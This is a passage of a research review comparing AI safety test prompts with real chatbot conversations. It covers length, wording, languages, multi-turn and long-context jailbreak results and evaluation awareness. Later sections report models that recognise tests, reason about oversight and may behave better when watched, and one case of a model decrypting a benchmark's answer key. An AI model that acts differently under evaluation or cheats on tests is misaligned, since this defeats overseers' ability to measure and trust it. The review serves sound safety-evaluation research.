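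WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, so 39% of turns open a conversation and the other 61% depend on earlier turns. ShareChat conversations average 4.62 turns, so 22% of turns are openings. The ShareChat average varies by product, from 5.28 turns for ChatGPT to 1.41 for Perplexity, where people mostly look something up and leave. Yan and colleagues give a median of two turns for ShareChat and one for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

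A test made of isolated prompts, like most of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, covers only the opening turns of conversations. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes AdvBench's prompts as short and written like instructions, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still sends them word for word, each as a standalone message. Even a test that perfectly matched WildChat's opening messages would leave out three in five of the dataset's turns.

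### What the messages look like

One WildChat message reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". The user doesn't ask a question and might want to know about the price, the paperwork or the engine. In another message, the user asks for a "ceer model paragraph" about preserving "africa's national rainforest", presumably for school. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real prompts often leave out what the user wants, so the model needs more than one exchange to help. Test prompts are usually explicit, partly because a grader has to know what a harmful answer would contain.

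Users also change the subject without warning. One asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then in the next message requested code for a web page that splits a bill. Each message is easy to answer alone, but together they raise the harder question of whether the model should mention the first one again. Testing each prompt separately would miss this. Some users switch languages in the middle of a message.

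In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four turns on one task, then had language models play users with the same tasks. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, or about 21 per turn. Simulated users run on GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation. Real messages also contain more mistakes than most simulated ones.

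An automatic grammar checker found errors in the real messages at three to five times the rate in messages from GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3. GPT-5.2 made slightly more errors than real people when told only to act as a human user, so simulated users don't have to write cleanly. Simulated users also praised the chatbot more and volunteered more about themselves. Liu and colleagues warn that tests relying on them may make chatbots look better than they are. (A grammar checker probably counts some slang and pasted code as errors, so the comparison is more informative than the rate itself.)

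### Pasted text and personal information

Users paste in whatever they need help with. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found work emails with names and prices, a line from a bank statement, and program code that still contained its access token, a secret key that lets a program use an online service. They ran a commercial detector of personal information on 5,000 English WildChat conversations, no more than one per IP address. It found personal information in over 70% of user queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove such details. It also found some in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where people might not realize they are disclosing anything.

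The 70% overstates how many people can be identified. The detector counts the names of organisations and fictional characters, and it wrongly labelled some pieces of code as web addresses. None of the items it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank numbers, though most were access tokens, which can be just as sensitive. Anthropic's much stricter test, which counts only conversations that could identify someone, gave about 10% on Claude.ai.

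The detector also misses a lot of sensitive information. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive subject that standard detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked about the "age requirement for takind steroids in estonia", which reveals something about the user's habits without including a name or number.

Pasted text also makes it harder to tell what the user intends. Someone who pastes a threatening letter and asks how to reply sends the words of a threat without threatening anyone. Code creates a similar problem. AdvBench includes 129 requests for malicious programs, each stating in a sentence what the program should do. A user who pastes 300 lines of code and asks why it crashes may not mention the program's purpose, so a model has to work it out from the code.

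Studies of what people ask for often remove very short and very long messages first. Zheng and colleagues' topic map leaves out prompts under 32 characters or over 1,536 (roughly 380 tokens), which excludes both "make it shorter" and the pasted contract. In the earlier example of 97 short messages and three huge ones, the upper limit alone would remove 3% of the messages and 93% of the text.

### Experiments on wording

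These differences matter for safety testing only if they change how models respond. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent five models 370 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Claude labelled the replies, and its labels agreed well with a human's (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on whether a reply was unsafe).

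| Model | Unsafe replies, original wording | Unsafe replies, average of the five forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% |

Depending on the model, 5–13% of the prompts got a safe reply in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Chance doesn't seem to explain this, because Zhou's group sent each original prompt five times to two of the models, with random variation set to the minimum, and found no new unsafe replies.

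Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original wording makes models look safer than they are. That is true for a person who tries several wordings until one works, but the average rate was lower than the original rate for three of the five models. The average is closer to what happens when someone sends a request once, in whatever words come to mind. The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025 and limited replies to 256 tokens, so they would have missed anything unsafe that came later in a reply.

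Rewording also caused new refusals. Of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, 6–18% drew an answer in the original form and a refusal in another.

*Mood Matters* (2026) compares requests in different grammatical forms and reports the most refusals for commands and statements. Refusal rates were 100% for harmful commands and 98% for harmful statements, but also 25% and 30% for harmless ones. AdvBench's prompts are commands, so a model may refuse them more often than it refuses people who ask questions or type fragments.

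None of the forms Zhou and colleagues tested introduces spelling mistakes. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that slight changes to prompts significantly shifted the measured failure rates of older open models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, so typing errors could plausibly matter too. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by adding errors to the same 370 prompts at the rate Liu and colleagues found in real messages, then counting both new unsafe replies and new refusals.

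### Experiments on long inputs

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. With random filler after the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the filler grew. The paper's abstract gives Grok's final rate as about 10%, but the results section says the rate halved. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.

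Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm, because long inputs also made the agents worse at completing tasks. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 nano's fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

Grok 4 Fast's performance dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the average Claude Code session in *TraceDance* ends within that range. But random tokens are a poor imitation of a coding session. GPT-4.1 nano performed better with ordinary prose than with random tokens, and filler reduced performance less when it came before the task, where an agent's earlier work would normally be. The experiment is a good reason to test agents at realistic lengths, but it doesn't show whether a current model would refuse more or less often.

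### Experiments on many turns

Models also give more unsafe replies as a user persists. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) uses 500 three-turn medical conversations drafted by a language model and reviewed by two physicians. In the first message of each, the user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks about medication. The user's next two messages pursue the same aim in other ways and are identical for every model.

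Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. This rate ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ranking the models by this rate instead of by the share of first replies that were unsafe reversed the order of four of the 28 pairs, so a single-turn test would have ordered most pairs the same way.

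Under Jamil and Schmitt's strict definition, a reply that recommends a drug is unsafe even if it also urges the user to see a doctor. Their design can't separate the effect of a second turn from the effect of a different question. Their simulated users always continue after a refusal, whereas *RAW* found that refusals often made real users less likely to write again. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, found a similar decline in safety, with the median score dropping from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5 over three turns.

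Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, went much further. They had GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B each talk to a copy of itself that played a persistent user with a harmful aim. On the first turn, 85–100% of replies were safe. By the sixth turn, the share was 38–61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15–44%. (The paper's "depth" counts the user's messages and the replies separately, so its depth of 101 is 51 turns.)

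The sixth-turn result is more relevant to ordinary use because very few WildChat conversations last close to 51 turns. The experiment also used only two starting prompts, one about medical treatment and one about weapons, so its thousands of conversations give precise estimates for those two requests but little information about others. The user keeps pressing throughout, so the experiment can't show that length alone makes replies less safe.

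Later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful, but the replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest this happened because earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely, though they caution that their classifier may have missed veiled requests.

Replies can get worse even when the user isn't hostile. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) had a model play a child who asks follow-up questions, and the replies of several open models steadily declined in quality. Tests of over-refusal have begun to include longer conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), for example, pairs 580 single prompts with a separate multi-turn set.

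*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke one of the test's requirements. A single-turn test would miss all of these failures. The selection includes only conversations with failures, so it doesn't give a failure rate, but dividing their number by the number of all WildChat conversations of the same length would give one.

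## The languages of real requests and of safety tests

Nearly half of the user turns in WildChat are in a language other than English, while published safety tests are mostly in English. A model can respond differently to the same request in another language, so an English-only test may give the wrong failure rate for much of a service's traffic.

### Languages in the public logs

Zhao and colleagues measured the first three logs below, and Yan and colleagues measured ShareChat.

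| Log | English | Largest other languages listed | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.9% | Chinese 13.4%, Russian 11.6% | Turns |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | Russian 2.8%, Chinese 2.5% | Turns |
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | French 1.9% | Turns |
| ShareChat | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0%, all others under 3% | Conversations |

Each dataset's mix of languages depends on who heard about the service and who had no better option. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, which account for 30% of WildChat's IP addresses. A free GPT-4 chatbot that needed no account presumably appealed to people who couldn't sign up for ChatGPT.

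LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site that kept visitors interested with model rankings, which probably appealed most to English-speaking AI hobbyists. The site's default model, Vicuna, was fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, which are overwhelmingly in English, so it may have worked badly in other languages. ShareChat contains links that people often post on X, Reddit and Discord. X is unusually popular in Japan, which may explain why 18% of ShareChat is in Japanese.

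The number of languages in a log depends on the counting method. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages for LMSYS-Chat-1M, with Portuguese the most common after English, while Zhao and colleagues report 65 for the same log and don't list Portuguese separately. The two teams used different detection software, and Zhao's team ignored languages with 100 or fewer prompts when counting those in WildChat. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 65 languages in 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. Language detectors often misread short messages, so some of the languages it found may be errors, but the conversations clearly aren't all in English, even in an English-speaking country.

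### English as a second choice

Only 27% of WildChat's IP addresses came from the United States, Britain and Canada, but English made up about twice that share of turns. Much of the English must therefore come from people elsewhere, unless users in those three countries wrote far more than everyone else.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) compared the languages used in 686,722 Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 with the languages people speak in each country. English was strongly overrepresented in Asia and Africa, and the languages that models handled poorly were especially underrepresented. Many people apparently wrote in English because the chatbot was worse in their own language.

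The sample has at most 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, so a tiny island counts about as much as India. It therefore can't show what share of Copilot's traffic was in English, but it does suggest that a log can understate demand for other languages. If models improve in Telugu or Hausa, more people may switch to those languages, and a 2024 log would then be a poor guide to the later language mix.

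None of these sources shows which languages people use with ChatGPT today. Chatterji and colleagues reported in 2025 that ChatGPT was growing fastest in lower- and middle-income countries. Some newer evidence comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), who paid 1,252 people in four such countries (India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan) to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. Their paper has the same main title as Chatterji's, *How People Use ChatGPT*. The 202,590 conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026.

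Translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria, and health in India and Brazil. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's fixed categories would hide some of these differences, because "practical guidance" covers both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that English-first evaluation will miss the typical conversation in these markets. Their participants do paid online tasks and two thirds are men, so the sample doesn't represent any of the four countries.

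### Messages in two languages

Some users mix languages within one message, which linguists call code-switching. One WildChat user asked in Chinese how to write a paper's introduction but used the English word "introduction" ("论文的introduction怎么写"). Another asked in Chinese for a short English dialogue between a student and a psychologist and specified in English that it should cover "what, why and how".

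These messages are hard to place in a table of language shares because Zhao and colleagues' software labeled each turn with a single language. The first example would probably count as Chinese. A test with separate English and Chinese sections would not cover either example.

The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) cites research in which mixing languages made malicious queries significantly more harmful. Attackers can mix languages deliberately, but the mixed-language examples from WildChat are ordinary schoolwork, so a filter that flagged mixed language would inconvenience many innocent people.

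### Topics and accuracy outside English

*Clio*, Anthropic's study of Claude.ai, also found differences between languages. Economic theory, care for ageing populations, and anime and manga were significantly more common in non-English conversations than in English ones, and elder care was especially common in Japanese and Chinese. Anthropic measured this by comparing a language's share of each cluster with its share of the whole sample. Several clusters can cover the same subject, though, so another cluster about elder care could have a different mix of languages.

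Anthropic checked whether its summaries and clusters were equally accurate in 15 languages, using 1,243 to 1,357 synthetic conversations in each. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, with Japanese at 94.4% and Hindi at 94.1%. These differences are too small to explain a large gap in topics between languages.

The check is less reassuring for safety research, because Anthropic broke down accuracy by language only for ordinary topics, and Clio was less accurate on harmful ones. The list included Afrikaans but no other language native to sub-Saharan Africa, such as Swahili or Hausa.

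### Languages in safety tests

*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety data sets, found that English dominates them and calls the shortage of non-English sets the most apparent gap in the field. It attributes the shortage partly to who publishes such data.

The best-known multilingual test sets were made in different ways. XSafety, from *All Languages Matter* (2023), covers 14 kinds of risk in ten languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) reports that XSafety was made by translating existing prompts into nine languages, and that every model tested on it gave more unsafe replies outside English. PolygloToxicityPrompts uses naturally occurring text in 17 languages to test for toxic replies. AraTrust has multiple-choice questions that people wrote in Arabic.

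A data set that includes many languages may still cover some of them poorly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 data sets separately. Some text that its creators described as native was machine-translated from English. One project put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation and checking steps, but only the Swahili met the project's quality standard.

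Onuoha and colleagues found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Sexual content is by far the most common flagged category in WildChat. If Hausa speakers make similar requests, the tests for their language leave out the most common kind of flagged request.

### The same prompts in several languages

The simplest way to measure the effect of language is to translate one set of prompts and give every version to the same model. *S-Eval* (2024) used Google Translate to put its prompts into French and Korean, then translated the replies into English for scoring. Replies were less safe in languages with less available text. Translation can change a reply's meaning, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

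Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, took much more care over translation, combining human and machine translation and having native speakers check the results. Government AI safety institutes and similar offices tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full test had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, but some languages received only part of the set.

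Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't show which model got which score. Acceptability was usually slightly lower in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English level in all of them. Jailbreaks caused the most trouble, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

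English was not always the safest language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%. Cantonese prompts got better replies than their English versions as often as they got worse ones. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some categories, so a Kiswahili speaker's choice of model could matter more than the choice between English and Kiswahili. Each language had only one scored run and few reviewers, so small differences are unreliable.

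Suppose a model handles 10% of harmful requests badly in English and 20% in every other language. An English-only test would give a rate of 10%. The true rate would be 14.7% if harmful requests had the same language mix as all the turns in WildChat, and 12.2% if they had the LMSYS mix. Correcting an English test score requires knowing the language mix of harmful requests, which the overall shares don't give.

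Newer commercial models seem to have closed part of the gap. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model gave unsafe replies to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. In a 2026 replication on newer models, simply translating a harmful request mostly no longer worked, but jailbreaks spread over several turns still drew harmful replies 42–71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

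Onuoha and colleagues suggest that companies fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark and left the one that was harder to benchmark. That may be right, but multi-turn pressure also works well in English. Jamil and Schmitt's simulated patients eventually got an unsafe medical reply in 61% of conversations that had started safely. The 42–71% range would be evidence of a language gap only if the same attacks succeeded less often in English.

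### Harms that translation misses

A translated prompt can be grammatical but make little sense to the people who speak the language. One of the Telugu prompts asks whether a man living in Yokohama is a certain person's biological parent. The translation kept the Japanese names and places, although Telugu speakers live mostly in southern India. The reply was incoherent, switched between Telugu and English, and brought up the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. It probably harmed nobody's privacy, but counting it as safe would treat the model's inability to answer coherently as caution.

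What counts as harmful also depends on local law and custom. The Canadian team prepared its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, then judged the replies by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use became invalid as a result. Translating a test also can't add harms that its original authors never considered. In Pakistan, someone might ask for help writing a blasphemy accusation against a neighbour, which could put the neighbour's life in danger. A test author in California is unlikely to think of that request, so it would be missing from the Urdu translation.

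*IndicSafe* (2026) uses 6,000 prompts suited to South Asian culture, across 12 Indic languages. Of the 60,000 replies from ten models, 50.5% were safe, 18.7% were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. Grok 3 gave safe replies 84% of the time, while Qwen, a Chinese model, gave unsafe ones 49.5% of the time. These overall figures don't show how much of the failure is due to language.

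Safety tests that use the same prompts in every language allow a direct comparison but miss local harms. Writing separate prompts for each language covers those harms, but then a higher failure rate in Hindi than in English might only mean that the Hindi prompts were harder.

### Classifiers outside English

A language model's judgements can also be less reliable in some languages. Vij and colleagues had a third model score the replies and counted how often it disagreed with the human reviewers.

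| Language | Disagreement between model and human |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |

The model agreed with the reviewers more often in Kiswahili than in French or Japanese, so the ranking doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language. Different teams reviewed different languages, so the Japanese reviewers may simply have been stricter. When the model and the reviewers disagreed, it was most often because the model accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The model was therefore usually too lenient, and in Japanese the error was large enough to hide a gap between languages as big as the one the exercise found.

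Refusals are also hard to count. Models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would sound rude, so a program that looks for "I can't help with that" would miss some refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two refusal detectors on model replies in ten African languages. An existing detector found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the languages, and the researchers' own detector found more. They suggest this is partly because their detector can read longer texts without cutting them off. Part of an apparent safety gap between English and these languages could therefore come from the detector.

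The same problem affects the proportion of content flagged in public logs. Before running Detoxify on ShareChat, Yan and colleagues removed turns in languages it doesn't support. Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

OpenAI's classifier flagged about twice as large a share of user turns in WildChat as in the LMSYS log, and the true gap is probably wider if the classifier misses more harmful messages outside English. For example, suppose 5% of messages are harmful in every language, and a classifier catches 80% of them in English but only 40% in other languages. It would flag 3.6% of messages in a log with the LMSYS language mix and 3.1% in one with WildChat's, even though both logs contain the same share of harmful messages.

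## How models tell test prompts from real ones

Test prompts differ from real requests in topic, length, wording and language, and a capable model can use these differences to tell them apart. Its accuracy in sorting a mix of the two is an overall measure of how much they differ, and can reflect differences that researchers haven't listed or that text similarity scores miss. A model that can spot a test could also behave differently in it, which would make the results less trustworthy. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model recognising or reasoning about being tested.

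Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe how it worked. Needham's group collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They then put a fixed set of five questions to nine leading models to find out which kind each model took a transcript to be. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one:

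AUROC = Pr(*s*ₜ > *s*ᵣ) + ½ Pr(*s*ₜ = *s*ᵣ)

where *s*ₜ and *s*ᵣ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts.

### The GPT-5.2 experiment

Needham's group had to rely on public transcripts, but Williams and colleagues could use real ChatGPT traffic. They had GPT-5.2 write replies in real conversations, replayed ones (where the model writes a new final reply to a past conversation), and six kinds of evaluation. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each full record and classified it as real traffic or a test. Two monitors also read the first copy's reasoning. One looked for explicit statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator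 might like.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | States in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests (covert misbehaviour, such as sabotage) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests (tasks that tempt a model to cheat) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
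| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Judging by its reasoning, the detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms were mostly conversations in which users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork, where a pasted exam question looks the same as one in a test. Because of such false alarms, a model that behaved better whenever it took a conversation for a test would also behave better in about one in 19 real conversations.

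A detector with these error rates has an AUROC of about 0.97. On the 746 transcripts in EvalDetectBench, the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of twelve models, scored 0.89. The scores probably differ mainly because four of OpenAI's six groups are tests of coding, mathematics or other capabilities, which don't look much like chat.

The near-100% figures apply to these six groups and may not hold for every safety test. None of the groups consists of short harmful requests like those in AdvBench or HarmBench. OpenAI also says that many of its own tests come from production traffic and don't have the problem. That is plausible for the Challenging Prompts, but the experiment didn't include them.

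OpenAI also suggests that models can't tell replayed conversations from real ones. The similar rates of 5.12% and 5.38% are encouraging, but OpenAI didn't ask the detector to tell the two apart. It did run that harder test on coding agents, where a model saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time when another model had to make up the tools' output without extra information. When the simulating model could consult the original session, the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

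### What gives a test away

Models also use the assistant's replies to judge whether a conversation is real. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions produced by each of the six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Which model had written a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, mainly because of its writing style. Replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. GPT-5.2 wrote all the replies in OpenAI's comparison, so this bias can't explain the results there, but it could affect a test that mixes real conversations from several assistants.

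Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested how much models rely on format to tell test prompts from real ones. They ran 37 open models on chat transcripts from Needham's set. The best scored 0.714, below the human baseline of 0.819 they cite. They then used prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some real-use prompts looked like benchmark questions and some test prompts looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, because it treated anything in benchmark format as a test.

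This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether models understand that they are being tested. It matters much less for measuring how much tests differ from real requests, since it confirms that many tests have a format that identifies them as tests.

Topic could also give safety tests away, and these experiments don't control for it well. Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* reports an AUROC of up to 0.83 for separating WildChat prompts from FORTRESS, a test set about national security and public safety, before the model had written anything. But most WildChat prompts are harmless, so the method may partly have been detecting dangerous subjects. A better comparison would pair each test prompt with a real harmful request on the same subject.

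### Three measures, three answers

OpenAI's three measures capture different things. For example, in a scheming test that checks whether a model will sabotage a safety evaluation, GPT-5.2 identified every case as a test when asked, reasoned about oversight in 96.5% of cases, and stated that it was in an alignment test in 43.7%.

That test also accounts for about 97% of the statements behind the 26.8% figure for scheming tests, and for roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations in the group. GPT-5.2 never made such a statement on eight of the other 14 tests. If all 15 tests counted equally, the average would be about 4.5%.

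The zeros for coding and mathematics occur partly because the monitor flagged only statements about alignment tests. The broader metagaming measure detected reasoning about oversight in 29% of SWE-Bench attempts, presumably because a hidden check decides whether the code passes.

The rates for real use are so low that a few errors by the monitor could noticeably change the ratio between them. The 0.018% is about 54 conversations out of 299,000, and the 0.007% for replay is about 21 out of 300,000.

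### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test could behave better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it expects no real consequences. Williams and colleagues had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about oversight influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average rating was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use.

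Most of that difference arises because such reasoning is much rarer in real use. Assuming conversations without it scored zero, its average influence where it occurred was about 82 in scheming tests, 96 in reward-hacking tests and 67 in real use. The monitors read only the model's reasoning and actions, so their ratings can't show what GPT-5.2 would have done without that thought.

To establish whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the model's belief or its reasoning. One way is steering, which strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern in the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness of a test increased covert misbehaviour and adding it reduced it. Similarly, an Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that suppressing one pattern linked to testing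 moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention testing less often. Other such patterns, and random ones used as a control, had much smaller effects.

Researchers have also changed what the model writes while reasoning, with conflicting results. Aranguri cites earlier work with Bloom, also from 2026, in which sentences about being in a test made Kimi K2.5, an open model, refuse more FORTRESS prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarises a study in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff wrote the start of the reasoning for several open models and found only a limited effect on their behaviour.

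The type of test a model suspects may explain part of the conflicting results. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with FORTRESS prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its ability than when it mentioned a test of its limits. An experiment that combined both types of suspicion could find almost no effect.

Changing the prompt is simpler but harder to interpret. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 HarmBench prompts in several versions and measured how often the models complied:

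- 18.0% for the original prompts
- 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response
- 12.2% when it added that the situation was real

Telling the models that the situation was real made them comply less, perhaps because any such remark makes a request seem more serious. If they had been refusing only because they suspected a test, they should have complied more. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2-7B, but most of the effects on individual models were not statistically significant.

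Recognising a test can also lead to cheating. Heidari and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 1,266 problems from BrowseComp, a web-search test, it worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key in two cases. It tried to do so in 16 others.

A simple calculation limits how much stated awareness can distort a failure rate. Suppose a model never fails in replies where it states that it is in a test, and would otherwise have failed in those replies as often as in the rest. If such replies make up a share *a* of the total and the measured failure rate is *m*, the rate without recognition is

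*m* ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 26.8%, the formula gives a limit of 1.37 times the measured rate. With the sabotage test's figure of 43.7%, the limit is 1.78 times. Both are much smaller than the 300-fold gap that an unrepresentative mix of prompts can create. But GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked. If models also behave differently when they recognise a test without saying so, *a* could be close to 1, and the formula would no longer give a useful limit.

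### What silence does not prove

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for this in the internal activity of six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested real use or a test, and averaged the differences in activity between the prompts in each pair. They then measured how strongly new prompts produced the same pattern. In every model, at the layer where the method worked best, this measure separated WildChat prompts from test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts. The strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which replies would show signs of awareness, with a rank correlation below 0.19.

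The 93.9% figure is less solid than it looks, because how often models appear to be silent depends partly on how the judge scores replies. The judge used a scale from 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower score when unsure. When it used a scale from 0 to 100 instead, it gave more than half of the fine-tuned Olmo models' replies a score above zero, and most of these scores were near the top of the scale. Heidari and colleagues say their findings are much the same on either scale, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

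Aranguri measured how likely Kimi K2.5 was to mention a test, whether or not it did, by calculating the probability at each sentence break in its reasoning that the next words would be "The user might be testing". On FORTRESS prompts, that probability was nearly the same in replies that mentioned testing and replies that didn't. Whether a given reply mentioned testing explained only 0.4% of the variation in that probability, compared with 24.9% for whether any of 100 replies to the same prompt did. When a single reply doesn't mention testing, that may therefore be mostly due to chance.

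*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while it was responding. One solution is to train a model to have a visible habit when it believes it is being tested. The models in *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, for example, learned to add type hints (optional labels in Python code). If such a model adds unusually many hints, it has probably recognised a test, even if it doesn't mention one. This helps researchers check their detection methods, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models recognise tests without saying so.

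Developers have started to report how often their models mention being tested, alongside their safety results. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam mentioned being tested about as often on safety tests as on ordinary deployment prompts, except on the jailbreak test. The report cautions that a low rate doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, even if they don't say so. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and others that suggests this. After training on documents about how evaluations are designed, models scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning that they were in a test. Aranguri, however, considers it possible that recognition changes behaviour only when the model states it in writing, in which case silent recognition would matter less.

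## Whether test scores predict harmful outputs after release

A test score might predict how often a released model will produce harmful replies. It might instead predict only whether that rate will rise or fall when a company replaces one model with another, or which of several models or harms will turn out worst. A test can do one of these well and the others badly. If its failure rates are all 300 times the rates after release, it is useless for estimating how often harmful replies occur, but it may still rank five models correctly, which is enough for someone choosing among them.

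Checking whether test scores predict harmful outputs after release requires measuring the same model both on test prompts and in real use. Outsiders rarely have data on real use, so most of the evidence comes from one old public log and one study by OpenAI.

### Six models in the LMSYS log

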